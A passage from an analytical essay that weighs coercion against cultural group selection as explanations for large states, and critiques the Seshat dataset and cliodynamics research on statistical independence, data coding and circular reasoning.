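States may owe their size to coercion instead of cooperative norms. Suppose a king takes over the canal and its thousand farmers. His guards fine every idler 2 units, so everyone works and ends up 4 units better off than if nobody worked. The king taxes each farmer 3 units and pays the guards from the tax. Each farmer still gains 1 unit, and punishment is not altruistic because the guards are paid for it. If the farmers have nowhere else to go, the king can tax them 5 units each and leave them worse off than without the canal.

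Several theories explain the state by the power of elites. One holds that early states grew on cereals because elites could store and seize grain more easily than root crops. Another holds that human sacrifice frightened people into obedience. Singh, Glowacki and Wrangham make a closely related argument, that the powerful make rules to benefit themselves.

Coercion explains why millions of people pay taxes, but not why the guards who enforce payment stay loyal when they could desert, take bribes or overthrow the king. A thousand guards who trust each other can control a million people who don't, so coercion reduces the number of people whose cooperation needs explaining from millions to perhaps thousands. Turchin (2026), in *What is society?*, argues that a society depends on cooperative cohesion, particularly among its elites.

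Cultural group selection can also produce oppression, since a harsh institution spreads if it helps a society win wars. Turchin argues in *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025) that competition between societies produced both inequality and institutions that improve welfare. The existence of cruel empires therefore does not distinguish the two explanations, though other observations could.

| Observation | If states rest on coercion | If cultural group selection spread cooperative norms |
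|---|---|---|
| The government collapses | People soon stop maintaining shared works | People continue, at least for a time |
| A region has no rival states | Strong states still arise if farmers cannot leave | Such institutions remain rare |
| An institution limits rulers but strengthens the state | Rulers resist it, and it rarely spreads | It spreads from stronger states to weaker ones |

The Seshat tests bear mainly on the second row. War between societies predicted complexity much better than social classes or cereals did, which counts against theories based only on internal oppression. But cavalry helps a ruler control subjects as well as fight neighbours. Several chiefdoms in Hawaii competed until Kamehameha I acquired Western weapons and conquered the others. Turchin and colleagues cite his conquest as evidence for the role of military technology, but it does not show that his people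 had more cooperative norms than the people he defeated.

Testing the first row would require knowing what happened to canals and granaries in the decades after a government fell. Seshat records societies at intervals of a century, which is too coarse to show this. The third row is the most promising, because a ruler's self-interest does not easily explain laws that bind the ruler. Testing it would require tracing who adopted each law, from whom, and whether the adopters then did better.

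### How much history can test

The 373 societies in Seshat are far from independent cases. Many are successive states in the same region, and most of the large ones in Eurasia were in contact with each other. The statistical models allow for inheritance and for influence between neighbours, but they cannot turn the spread of one invention, such as cavalry, into several independent cases. Predicting societies left out of the calculation, as Turchin and colleagues did in 2022, is a useful but not fully independent check, because those societies share much of their history with the rest.

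The retraction showed that results also depend on how researchers turn scattered evidence into numbers. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, reviewed 127 works in cliodynamics, which applies mathematical models to history. Turchin wrote or co-wrote about a third of them, and 16 took their data from Seshat. Agreement between several of these papers is therefore weaker support than agreement between independent teams. Historians could provide more scrutiny, but few seem to read this work. Scheidel checked the 20 most recent citations of Turchin's 2003 book on cliodynamics and found only one historical paper, on Byzantium.

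The last difficulty is the risk of circular reasoning. If Rome's institutions count as useful because Rome became large, Rome's size cannot also be evidence that useful institutions make states large. The 2022 analysis partly avoids this by using each century's features to predict the next century's complexity. But its measures of government still describe complex states, and they do not indicate whether people cooperated willingly.

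Societies that failed are as informative as those that succeeded, and *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (2021) reports that societies have often lost size and complexity, although gains seem to have been more common. Researchers would test the theory more fairly by deciding in advance which institutions should help, then comparing states that had them with equally large and well-armed rivals that did not. The Inca and other American states would be a good place to start, because most of the theory's support came from the lands that cavalry reached first.
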